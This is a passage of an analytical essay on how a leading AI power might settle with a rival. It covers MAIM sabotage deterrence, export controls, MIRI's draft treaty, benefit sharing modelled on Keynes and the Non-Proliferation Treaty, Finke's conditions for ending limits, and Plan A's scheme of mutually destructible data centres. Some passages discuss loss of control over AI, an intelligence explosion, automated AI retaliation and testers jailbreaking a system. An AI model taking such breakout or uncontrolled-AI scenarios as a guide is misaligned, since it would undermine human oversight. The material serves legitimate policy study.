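Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states can restrain one another without signing anything. They describe a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for AI dominance must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals would act whether they feared the state would control its AI or lose control of it.

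They would begin with espionage, then quietly corrupt training data or model weights, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian nuclear equipment. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that defence is impractical. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars and still leave the project exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

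*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), argues that a voluntary moratorium is unlikely to hold. Armed forces want the capabilities that a pause is meant to prevent, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Without the threat of force, it argues, states would break any treaty. MIRI's draft agreement would also back its limits with force, but it would set out in advance what each state may build, how inspectors will check and what evidence justifies an attack. Under MAIM, each state judges for itself which projects are intolerable.

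MAIM also gives the leader no special protection. A leader racing for a monopoly would be the most obvious target, and a weaker rival with capable hackers could sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore offers little support to a leader that wants to hold its rival back while advancing freely.

To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to clarify which hostile acts are more serious than others, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. The threat of sabotage would also give states leverage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran everyday AI services. AI systems might conduct some of these inspections and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets to human inspectors. MAIM could therefore lead to many of the arrangements that a treaty would contain.

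Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a standoff would last, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what states have to detect and destroy. Some states may also be unable to do enough damage by sabotage or cyberattack, which would leave them few ways to protect themselves against an opponent close to decisive superiority. Still, they do not reject deterrence outright. They point out that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and that a delay would give technical safety research more time.

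### Strict denial without an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg want to limit what China can do with AI, but they think signing an agreement would defeat that purpose. They expect that American law would make American companies obey it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China would have reason to sign because it could cheat and because, being behind, it would gain from slowing the leader.

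They compare this with how Germany behaved under the Treaty of Versailles and how the Soviet Union behaved under nuclear arms control. The other powers knew that Germany was breaking the treaty, they write, but lacked the will to impose consequences, even when Hitler was open about his aims. They describe Soviet compliance as extremely poor and argue that American institutions prevented the United States from cheating in return. On this account, a democracy that signed an AI agreement would comply with it but fail to enforce it against its opponent.

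The Versailles comparison is a warning about weak enforcement, but it does not show whether the terms themselves drove Germany to break them. The claim that only one side would cheat is also mostly an assertion. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers make it harder for a democracy to hide a forbidden programme, but a rival cannot be expected to rely on them for its security.

The essay also says that AI is impossible to inspect. The same model can write a legal brief, prepare a phishing campaign and help to design proteins, and an inspector would see no change in what the owner possesses when the use changes. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section containing this argument. Katzke and Futerman raised the same difficulty about controlling AI in general, but it is a weaker objection to limits on training new models, such as MIRI's.

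Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing, software and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, rather than seek an agreement. The rival does not have to agree to this policy, but the leader must know where chips go. Their own essay reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks count against export controls as well as treaties, and export controls give the United States no right to inspect a data centre in China.

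Dodge and Hochberg are less concerned about leaks than MIRI would be, because a leader that only wants to stay ahead can tolerate some smuggling. But they cite estimates that the West's control over the critical inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, so a leader following their advice would need another policy once that control had weakened.

### Whether strict terms can last

The warning about democracies applies especially to MIRI's draft, which has no end date. If the agreement worked, no superintelligence would appear, and voters might wonder why they were paying for inspections and forgoing better AI. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft answers that political will for many policies has seemed absent until it suddenly appeared, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could produce it for this one. MIRI suggests starting with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as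 attacking critical infrastructure, followed by disclosures and tests of inspection methods, and then binding limits.

This explains why governments might find the will to sign, but it is weaker on how they would keep that will for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also foresee that world leaders may one day weigh the risk of somebody else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The leading state's resolve could therefore fail in two ways, by letting a rival cheat or by abandoning the agreement first.

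Strict terms may also create the fear that drives a rival to rebuild. A register of every large cluster would help inspectors, but it would also help anyone planning an airstrike, and Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. Their draft offers some reassurance by barring inspectors from removing data from training sites, allowing less intrusive inspections at sensitive facilities, and limiting the challenge inspections any country faces to 20 a year. MIRI argues that governments alarmed by superintelligence might attack one another even without an agreement, and that the agreement would give them other ways to resolve their suspicions.

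That defence is more persuasive when the strongest states all disclose their sites, since each then has something to lose. Under a one-sided settlement, only the restricted rival would have to reveal sites that could be targeted, and the leader's intentions can change too.

A strong rival may refuse to sign. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to act rather than accept a large disadvantage in AI. Scher and colleagues also say that an agreement must accommodate Chinese and American interests, and they expect other powerful states to join only if membership serves their security and economies. As one inducement, their draft would let members keep and buy AI chips under supervision, while normally forbidding sales to non-members.

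A leader can press a weaker country to accept deep cuts by threatening to withhold chips, but the threat has little effect on a rival that can make its own. To get such a rival to agree without defeating it, the leader would have to offer compensation or accept limits on its own programme. If it refused to do either, it could still try to keep technology from the rival, but it would have no agreement binding the rival and no inspectors in the rival's data centres.

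## The case for generous terms

Supporters of generous terms want a restricted rival to gain something from the settlement that it would lose by cheating. If a government receives money, medicines and AI services in return for closing its frontier laboratories, it must weigh the loss of those benefits against the value of a secret programme. The politicians who signed can also point to the benefits when opponents accuse them of surrender, and nationalists have fewer grievances to campaign on.

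Each of these effects depends on different terms. A benefit deters cheating only if the rival would lose it when caught. It helps moderates only if voters notice it, so cheaper electricity may help them more than a transfer to the treasury. A fixed date for the rival's return to equal standing may ease resentment more than any payment.

The invented numbers from the earlier model show why the timing of a benefit matters. A successful secret programme was worth 100 to the rival, detection was worth −50 and compliance was worth 0, so the rival complied if its chance of finishing undetected was at most one third. Suppose the leader gives the rival a benefit worth 20 at signing. The rival keeps it whatever happens, so all three values rise by 20 and the threshold stays at one third. The benefit may persuade the rival to sign, but it does not deter cheating afterwards.

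If the benefit arrives over time and stops when inspectors find a violation, compliance is worth 20 and detection is still worth −50. Success is worth 120, because a rival that cheats undetected keeps receiving the benefit. The threshold rises to 70/170, or about 41%. The generous case in the earlier table left out the benefits a cheating rival receives before it is caught. With them included, a rival that faces a 15% yearly chance of detection would rebuild after all, since rebuilding is worth about 25 and complying only 20.

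### Keynes on the peace of 1919

The economist John Maynard Keynes represented the British Treasury at the Paris Peace Conference and resigned over the terms for Germany. He then wrote the classic attack on a harsh settlement, *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (Keynes, 1920), in which he complained that the Treaty of Versailles contained "nothing to make the defeated Central Empires into good neighbors".

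Keynes's causal argument is mainly about hunger. Before the war, Europe's crowded industrial population had depended, with little margin, on coal, iron, transport and steady imports of food and raw materials. With that system broken, he expected living standards to fall until some people starved. Hunger would make some people lethargic but drive others to "a mad despair", and the desperate might overturn what was left of social order. He quoted a German report that 15 million Germans had lived by foreign trade, shipping and foreign raw materials, while the treaty took away the country's colonies, merchant fleet and foreign investments. He knew of no adequate answer to the report.

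Later in the book he wrote that if the victors deliberately impoverished Central Europe, he expected vengeance to follow, ending in a civil war between reaction and revolution that would destroy civilisation whoever won. He also thought people would not hand over part of their daily produce for long unless the payment seemed just. He accused the Allied leaders in Paris of humiliating a moderate German government whose survival was in the interest of conservatives across Europe. In these passages he did not predict that Germany would rearm in secret, and he allowed that years of quiet semi-starvation might come instead of an upheaval.

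His alternative would still have required Germany to pay $10 billion, less $2.5 billion credited for ships and other property already surrendered, with the rest due in thirty interest-free annual instalments. Germany would also have had to join a free trade union for ten years, after which membership would become voluntary. He wanted terms that Germany could meet and could see the end of. Historians still argue over whether events proved him right.

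An AI settlement that only stopped frontier training would not cause hunger, so the argument from hunger applies to it weakly. It would apply more strongly if the leader also cut the rival off from AI services while other economies grew rich on them. The argument about tribute applies better. A population that believed its data centres sat idle so that the leader could keep a monopoly might help its government evade the terms.

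### The nuclear bargain and its AI equivalent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy, and its members agree to help one another develop it. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

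In an AI equivalent, the restricted rival would stop training frontier models and admit inspectors, and the leader would let it use safe AI systems. Several proposals contain parts of this bargain. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative, whose members would get access to its technology if they accepted stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international project to develop advanced AI, a moratorium elsewhere, and benefits shared among all signatories, even those without access to the project's internal research. The bargain can also include a penalty for staying out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

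The promises in such drafts can be much vaguer than the restrictions. One article of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) commits states to collaborate "in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits of safe AI, but does not specify what anyone will receive or when. A government asked to close its data centres would be accepting a measurable loss in return for a stated intention to share benefits.

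The nuclear comparison is also limited because a reactor is a physical asset. A country that has built one with foreign help keeps it if relations sour, though it may need foreign fuel, while a country that uses a model on the leader's servers loses access once the leader closes the account. The nuclear bargain has not removed resentment, either. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that it created lasting inequalities between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which have become more contentious over time.

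### What the leader could offer

Dennis and colleagues sort benefit sharing into three kinds. States or companies can share resources for building AI, such as compute, data, trained staff and knowledge of training methods; access to finished systems; or the money that AI earns. Their report is mostly about poorer countries, but they briefly consider a scenario in which an extremely dominant United States offers competitors restricted and conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests would survive. They warn that such programmes would face greater political and security difficulties.

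**Payment for closed facilities.** The leader could buy the rival's chips and data centres. At the 2025 prices given earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. That would compensate the rival for its hardware but not for the profits and power the programme might have brought, which it may value far more. The rival could also sell its oldest chips to the leader and spend the proceeds on a hidden cluster. Annual payments that depend on inspection would give it more to lose, and paying displaced engineers to do other work would give them a stake in the settlement too.

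*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) describes how the United States could adjust the access it gives to its AI. It could offer narrow models for medicine or logistics, or general models one to three generations behind its best. It could also filter their answers, monitor their use and limit their speed. If customers send queries to a model that stays on American servers, the United States can cut them off at any time. This lets the leader punish cheating quickly, but the rival could be blackmailed once its hospitals and ministries depend on the service. The rival might also use the answers to train an imitation of the model. Handing over the weights would remove the dependence, but the leader could never take them back.

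**Medical and economic benefits.** New drugs, better diagnosis and modern power grids would reach ordinary people, who might then defend the settlement. Dennis and colleagues think narrow applications for health or farming carry fewer security risks than general-purpose AI. However, these benefits give the leader little leverage, because it cannot withdraw a drug formula after publishing it, and punishing cheating by withholding medicine would hurt patients who had no part in it. Markets may spread many of these benefits anyway, in which case the rival gains nothing extra by complying.

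**Security guarantees.** A frightened rival may care more about safety than income. Justen suggests American protection in a conflict, help with cyber defence and early warning, or a verifiable promise not to build AI with certain offensive capabilities. Some of these could create new dangers, such as by improving missile defences in a way that might upset deterrence between other states. The leader's promise not to attack is even harder to guarantee, because the rival must rely on the state it fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how states developing powerful AI might commit to restraint, lists the technical problems of proving claims about AI systems as unsolved. It adds that an agreement among several countries may allow stronger commitments than a state could make alone.

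The leader can set an end date for the limits, which costs no money and shows the rival that its lower rank is temporary. But that date may arrive before anyone knows how to build more powerful AI safely. The leader could instead promise to lift the limits when certain conditions are met. The two sides would then argue over who sets the conditions and who judges whether they have been met.

### Finke's proposal for ending the limits

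MIRI's draft agreement would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks how signatories would know when that point had come. Finke assumes a cap on training compute that binds the NATO countries and China but not some weaker states. Nobody can remotely shut down another signatory's chips, so signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations.

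Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement for good. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none that specified what achievement would end it. They mostly cover what happens when a member wants to leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions by four standards. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to game it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state, including a plausible way out. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

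| Condition for loosening or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low to medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
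| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness scores best on accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe, though governments might weigh the dangers differently and resent being overruled. The council could instead judge whether narrower problems have been solved, such as building a capable AI system that skilled testers cannot provoke into harmful answers. In one trial that Finke cites, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none defeated it on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

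Other conditions would let one party keep the limits from ending. If the cap stays until AI incidents stop, anyone who wants to keep it can stage an incident. If it stays until a particular state joins a global AI project, that state can prolong the cap by refusing to join. In a one-sided settlement, the leader would have the strongest reason to use either tactic, because the delay would do it little harm.

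Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. The cap would apply from the first day, and a new organisation would spend the five years working out the conditions for loosening it. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the signatories would then have to accept them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

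The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments that were unsure how to protect the ozone layer first committed to research. AI moves much faster than ozone depletion, so Finke would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the conditions for lifting them. The delay would also give time to see how safety research fares under the cap. Requiring the signatories' consent is meant to keep the organisation from setting terms that are too lax or too strict.

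A state could withdraw sooner, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke has in mind an outsider that acquires enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the signatories would have time to respond. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

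With a single restricted rival, the outcome would depend heavily on what happens to the limits if the parties disagree after five years. If the limits lapse, the rival can reject every proposed condition and wait. If they continue, the leader can do the same and make a temporary restriction permanent. Keynes saw this second problem in 1919 in the League of Nations, which could advise members to reconsider a treaty only by unanimous vote, a rule that favoured whoever liked the treaty as it was. A neutral body could decide instead, but then the leader would have to let outsiders release its rival from the limits. A compromise might raise the rival's cap slightly each year unless inspectors had found a violation, so that neither side could gain much by refusing to negotiate.

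### Benefits that help a rival rebuild

Benefits can help a rival rebuild the programme they are supposed to replace. Justen notes that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civil nuclear technology from the 1950s, may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI technology carries a similar risk, since chips supplied to run a hospital's models can also train new ones. Dennis and colleagues cite research on AI races in which sharing technology narrows the gap between states and tempts a lagging state to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

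In the model, the benefit worth 20 stops deterring the rival if it shortens rebuilding too much. With a 20% chance of detection each year, complying is still worth slightly more than rebuilding if the benefit cuts the work from five years to four. If it cuts the work to three years, rebuilding is worth about 37 and the rival cheats.

The leader can reduce this danger by choosing what it gives. Finished medicines and monitored access to models help a secret laboratory less than cash or chips do. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' computing jobs to check that nobody was using shared compute to train risky models. But the safest benefits may be worth too little to the rival. Justen separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which strengthens the recipient. He thinks a state might demand power sharing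 before it gave up its own advanced AI programme. Generous terms are therefore easier to design for a rival that surrenders only part of its programme.

### Payments that reward threats

Compensating governments for restricting dangerous programmes gives them a reason to start such programmes. Justen warns that states expecting large benefits for slowing down might speed up first to improve their bargaining position. A third country watching the settlement could see the same incentive, even if the original rival kept its word.

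The leader could announce a cut-off date and refuse to pay for anything built after it. This would work only if other states believed the refusal, and a leader that had already paid one rival to remove a danger would find it hard to convince the next. The leader could also offer similar benefits to every country that accepts the limits, including those with no frontier programme, so that no country could get more by making a threat. That would cost more, and the countries with the most to give up would still ask for more than the standard offer. Compensation based on the cost of complying would also favour countries with large programmes, because closing one costs more than promising never to start.

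A leader may still prefer to offer generous terms. If a settlement prevents a race that could end in war or loss of control, it might be worth having even if it encourages some later blackmail. The case is weaker if only a few states can build frontier AI and the leader could deny them chips at lower cost. Generous terms therefore make most sense for a rival that already has a strong programme and can sustain it without the leader's help.

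### Whether the leader would keep its promises

A promise of future benefits will influence the rival only as far as it trusts the leader to keep it. Rich countries have a poor record on a much smaller promise. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. Keynes argued that the Allies had broken a more serious promise, because Germany laid down its arms relying on assurances about the peace and then received terms inconsistent with them.

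A benefit that the leader cannot take back, such as a payment made before the rival disarms, might win the rival's trust but gives it no reason to go on complying, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A benefit that the leader can cancel at will deters cheating but leaves the rival unprotected if the leader reneges. Justen suggests placing valuable assets in escrow, where a third party holds them and a side that breaks the agreement loses its share. For instance, the leader could deposit ten years of payments, and the third party could release one instalment for each year in which inspectors found no violation. Escrow would work better for money than for access to AI, since no third party can hold a model that the leader has yet to build.

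The two sides could also move in small, reversible steps. In Justen's example, China halts part of its frontier work without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the United States breaks the deal. As with a reserve of idle chips, the rival relies less on the leader's word but could break out faster.

Even these arrangements might fail if the leader's AI became powerful enough. Justen considers a future in which new weapons and enormous wealth allow the leading state to break almost any commitment with little harm to itself. Losing an escrow deposit would not deter such a state. A rival that foresaw this might refuse an otherwise acceptable deal unless it also received some control over the leader's programme, such as a veto on developing or deploying the most advanced models.

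## The case for binding both sides

A rival may refuse to give up its own programme unless it gains some control over the leader's. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945, explains why a leader might agree to this.

In Ikenberry's account, the winner of a major war can dominate the weaker states, leave them to themselves, or use its temporary advantage to build an order they will accept. Domination takes a lot of resources because the winner has to keep forcing others to obey, and the winner's advantage will eventually fade. If the winner binds itself and the others to institutions with agreed rules, it gives up some of what its strength could win today. In return, the others comply more willingly, and the rules may still favour the winner decades later, when it could no longer impose them.

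Such institutions reassure weaker states only if they reduce the advantage that strength gives. Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which joined a standing alliance and consulted its allies instead of simply giving them orders. He thinks democracies are better at providing this reassurance because foreigners can follow their debates, lobby their officials and see policy changes coming. Dodge and Hochberg treat this openness as a handicap.

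The evidence from 1945 is weaker when applied to AI, for two reasons. The countries that accepted American leadership also wanted protection from the Soviet Union, so they might have accepted it on worse terms. The Soviet Union, the only state strong enough to compete with the United States, stayed outside the American-led alliance.

### Why restraint has to be costly

A rival cannot tell from a leader's statements whether the leader wants security or domination, because either kind of leader would claim to want security. The rival can learn more from an action that a leader seeking domination would consider too great a sacrifice.

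A restraint on the leader shows the rival that the leader has good intentions only if it would hurt a leader with bad intentions more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any leader gains 30 from the rival's signature. By capping its own training runs, a government that only wants security loses 10, while one that plans to dominate loses 50 because the cap blocks its plan. Only the first would accept the cap, so the rival can infer the leader's intentions from its choice. Both governments would declare peaceful intent, since they lose nothing by doing so, and both would spend 20 on foreign aid to get the signature, so neither step would help the rival tell them apart.

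But the cap shows only the intentions of the government that accepts it, and the next government can lift it. To reassure the rival for longer, the leader would have to make its restraint hard for later governments to undo, for example by giving the rival the means to punish a breach.

### How Plan A would work

The most detailed AI proposal of this kind is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Plan A lets both powers keep advancing at an agreed pace, whereas MIRI's draft agreement, which also binds both, would halt frontier training. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, described nuclear non-proliferation as a partial precedent, because there too the leading power restrained itself to get a deal.

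The two governments would start with the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes three steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They order chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors to check.
2. They locate the existing chips. The project estimates that the two sides could trace 98.5% of them, by finding the large data centres and following sales records.
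3. They move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop.

Kokotajlo puts the initial monitoring hardware at a few billion dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the cost of each new data centre.

The companies would then have to publish how they train their models, including architectures, methods and safety techniques, while customers' conversations stayed private. Outsiders could spot dangerous practices, and safety researchers could build on one another's work. Publication would also let other companies and countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears a monopoly on AI almost as much as AI that nobody can control. This is probably the biggest sacrifice the plan asks of the leader, whose lead depends on the knowledge it would give away.

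Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator. The two countries would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time. In the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts, they would pause and have those systems work on making more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, or later if the safety problem remained unsolved.

Plan A limits both sides but gives them unequal shares of computing power. Tom Davidson gives the figures in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. In 2040 the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. A fixed proportion can bind both sides without making them equal, as the naval ratios of 1922 did. But Plan A would shift the proportion in China's favour, since before the deal China holds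 8% and the United States 80%.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A lets the world keep building data centres, which makes a later collapse of the deal more dangerous. The project fears an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems automate AI research and each generation speeds up the next. According to Davidson, total compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and the project estimates that every tenfold increase makes such an explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

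A party planning a breakout would therefore have more to gain the longer the settlement lasted. It could also start using any algorithms that companies had published but regulators had banned.

The project proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other government to keep running. If China found that the United States had broken the deal, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States could do the same to China.

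The locations are meant to avoid a war. The United States could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the equipment before Chinese troops seized it. If the sites were far from the opponent, the two sides might fight over them, or the opponent might decide that destroying them was too much trouble.

After the destruction, each side would rely on a reserve of stored chips proportional to what it held before the deal. The table uses Davidson's figures, with the world's compute before the deal set to 100.

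| | United States | China | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |
| In 2040, if the deal holds | 350,000 | 200,000 | 1.75 to 1 |
| After both sides' new compute is destroyed | 80 | 8 | 10 to 1 |

If the threat works, neither side can use the compute it gained under the deal to win the race that follows. China would have little reason to break out of the deal, since it would lose nearly all its compute and return to a tenfold disadvantage. The United States would lose almost as large a share but regain its tenfold lead, so an American government that cared more about staying ahead than about wealth might be tempted to end the deal. The reserve makes the plan easier for the United States to accept, but it also makes American restraint easier to abandon, and so less reassuring to China.

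Chips one side had hidden elsewhere would survive the destruction, and they would matter more once both sides were relying on small reserves. The threat of destruction therefore works better against open breakout than against covert rebuilding.

Davidson doubts that the threat would work even against breakout. Inspectors might need days to confirm a violation, and by then the explosion could be over, or the violator could have copied its model weights and algorithms to a safe place. The violator might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres. A third strong power makes the threat even harder to carry out. If some of Europe's data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European project.

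But his greatest worry is that the victim would decide not to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to launch first and suffer the reply. In Plan A, the side that kept the agreement has to start the destruction, knowing that it will lose its own data centres too. If China kept the deal and the United States broke it, China might prefer to race, because retaliation would destroy its own AI economy and leave it with a smaller share of the world's compute than before, and the United States might already have pulled ahead.

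As an illustration, if the victim values its data centres at 100 and puts the harm from losing human control over AI at 1,000, it retaliates only if it expects this to cut the chance of losing control by more than ten percentage points. The victim could lose assets worth far more than 100, because Plan A would also put chip factories and robots in zones the other side can destroy, so that a violator could not quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, those zones could contain most of the physical economy.

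Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but also make a false alarm harder to stop. If such a system had a 1% chance each year of destroying the data centres by mistake, the chance over ten years would be nearly 10%.

False alarms are a serious problem because a violation may be hard to recognise. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous AI takeoff had begun. A government might also use the threat for unrelated purposes. China could gain by destroying everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. China, meanwhile, might fear an unstable American president.

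Davidson's alternative is to stop building data centres and chip factories, and let capabilities grow slowly through better software. This would leave much less computing power available for a sudden race. The two countries could still add chips later if software proved the more dangerous route, whereas removing existing chips would be much harder. One contributor to Plan A takes a similar view in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, estimating that heavy restrictions on the supply of compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware, and that large models which reason in readable language may be easier to supervise than smaller, more efficient ones. Davidson remains unsure which approach is safer.

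### How long the deal might last

Plan A does not expect the deal to be secure. Its supplement on the deal's decline estimates about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. This estimate is a judgement rather than a measured rate. If the yearly risk were constant, it would be a little over 6%, and the deal would have only about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years.

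One member of the team considers a breakdown of the deal a greater danger than a covert project. He gives a covert project about a 20% chance of overtaking the deal or forcing the others to abandon it. He thinks a successful covert project would be worse than a breakdown, but only about 1.3 times as bad. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity makes breakdown roughly twice as great a danger.

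Past arms control partly supports this pessimism. Alexander cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties between the United States and Russia, which held for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last of them expired in 2026. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that over the past 20 years the two countries have ignored, suspended, left or violated many arms control treaties, partly because some strategists came to see them as too constraining. These cases show that powerful states do abandon agreements, but a few treaties on nuclear and conventional weapons cannot justify a figure as precise as 48%.

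The Russian suspension also shows how a deal can weaken without ending. Russia stopped complying with the treaty's inspection and notification rules, citing the war in Ukraine, but did not formally withdraw, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) recounts. Under Plan A, a similar step would force the other side to choose between destroying the data centres over a refused inspection, which might wreck both economies for nothing, and waiting, which might lose it the chance to stop a breakout.

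The plan treats any agreement as unlikely to last for decades, so it has the two countries use the time to build AI that can help with safety research. The risk of a breakdown might fall once reliable lie detectors exist. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage in which they make agreements more stable, since anyone who refused the test would need an excuse. In the scenario this happens only in 2037, so the deal would first have to survive most of the decade without them.

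### Who decides what is allowed

Plan A covers monitoring and destroying compute in much more detail than settling disagreements. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. More generally, Plan A predicts that countries will ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, weighted by their bargaining power.

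*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements are supposed to limit bargaining by force. The World Trade Organization's procedure for settling disputes, for example, is meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. Governments would want to know how they would settle a quarrel before they gave each other the power to wreck their economies. The paper compares the plan as written to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It also suggests that the lack of a dispute procedure is probably deliberate, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend to displease Beijing, and neither would want other countries to have the deciding vote.

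A co-author replied that the team had debated how much structure the plan should include and would welcome a better design. He argued that even a loose arrangement, with open research and the threat of destruction, would be better than the present race. The critic answered that governments might never sign it, because they would be accepting a definite danger to their economies to avoid a vague one from AI.

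Ikenberry's theory supports the critic. He expects weaker states to trust institutions that reduce the influence of raw power, and a rule weighted by bargaining power does the opposite. Mutual destruction would limit what the United States could do with its lead, but day to day the stronger side would still get its way more often. A restricted rival would be better protected if, say, new bans needed both governments' consent or a neutral panel ruled on disputed techniques. However, requiring consent could produce deadlock, and a panel would give outsiders power over both countries.

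The two governments could also bind each other while leaving their own citizens exposed. Under Plan A, systems guaranteed to keep no records of consumers' conversations may use up to 100,000 H100-equivalents, while inference without that guarantee may use up to 100 billion. The critic notes that neither government would suffer if both dropped even this small protection. The author replied that the plan could work with the guarantee covering a much larger share, and that surveillance would be worse if only a few companies controlled frontier AI.

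### Terms that both capitals could accept

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman thinks the plan fails at an earlier stage, because no version of it would appeal to both governments. He accepts that both could fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites connected to the military. Beijing would be attracted by access to American algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead less as arms control than as containment enforced by technology. Better verification can't solve this, because it only shows whether a state keeps promises it has already chosen to make.

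American opinion partly supports him. Anthropic has argued in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that tighter controls could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Under Plan A, Washington would give up the lead that Anthropic wants it to secure.

A simple model shows when a bargain is possible. Suppose that winning the race is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. Washington believes it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing believes its own chance is 50%. Both put the risk of catastrophe in a race at c. Without a deal, Washington expects 0.8(1 − c) and Beijing expects 0.5(1 − c). If the deal avoids the catastrophe and lets them divide the prize, they can both do better only if

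1.3(1 − c) < 1,

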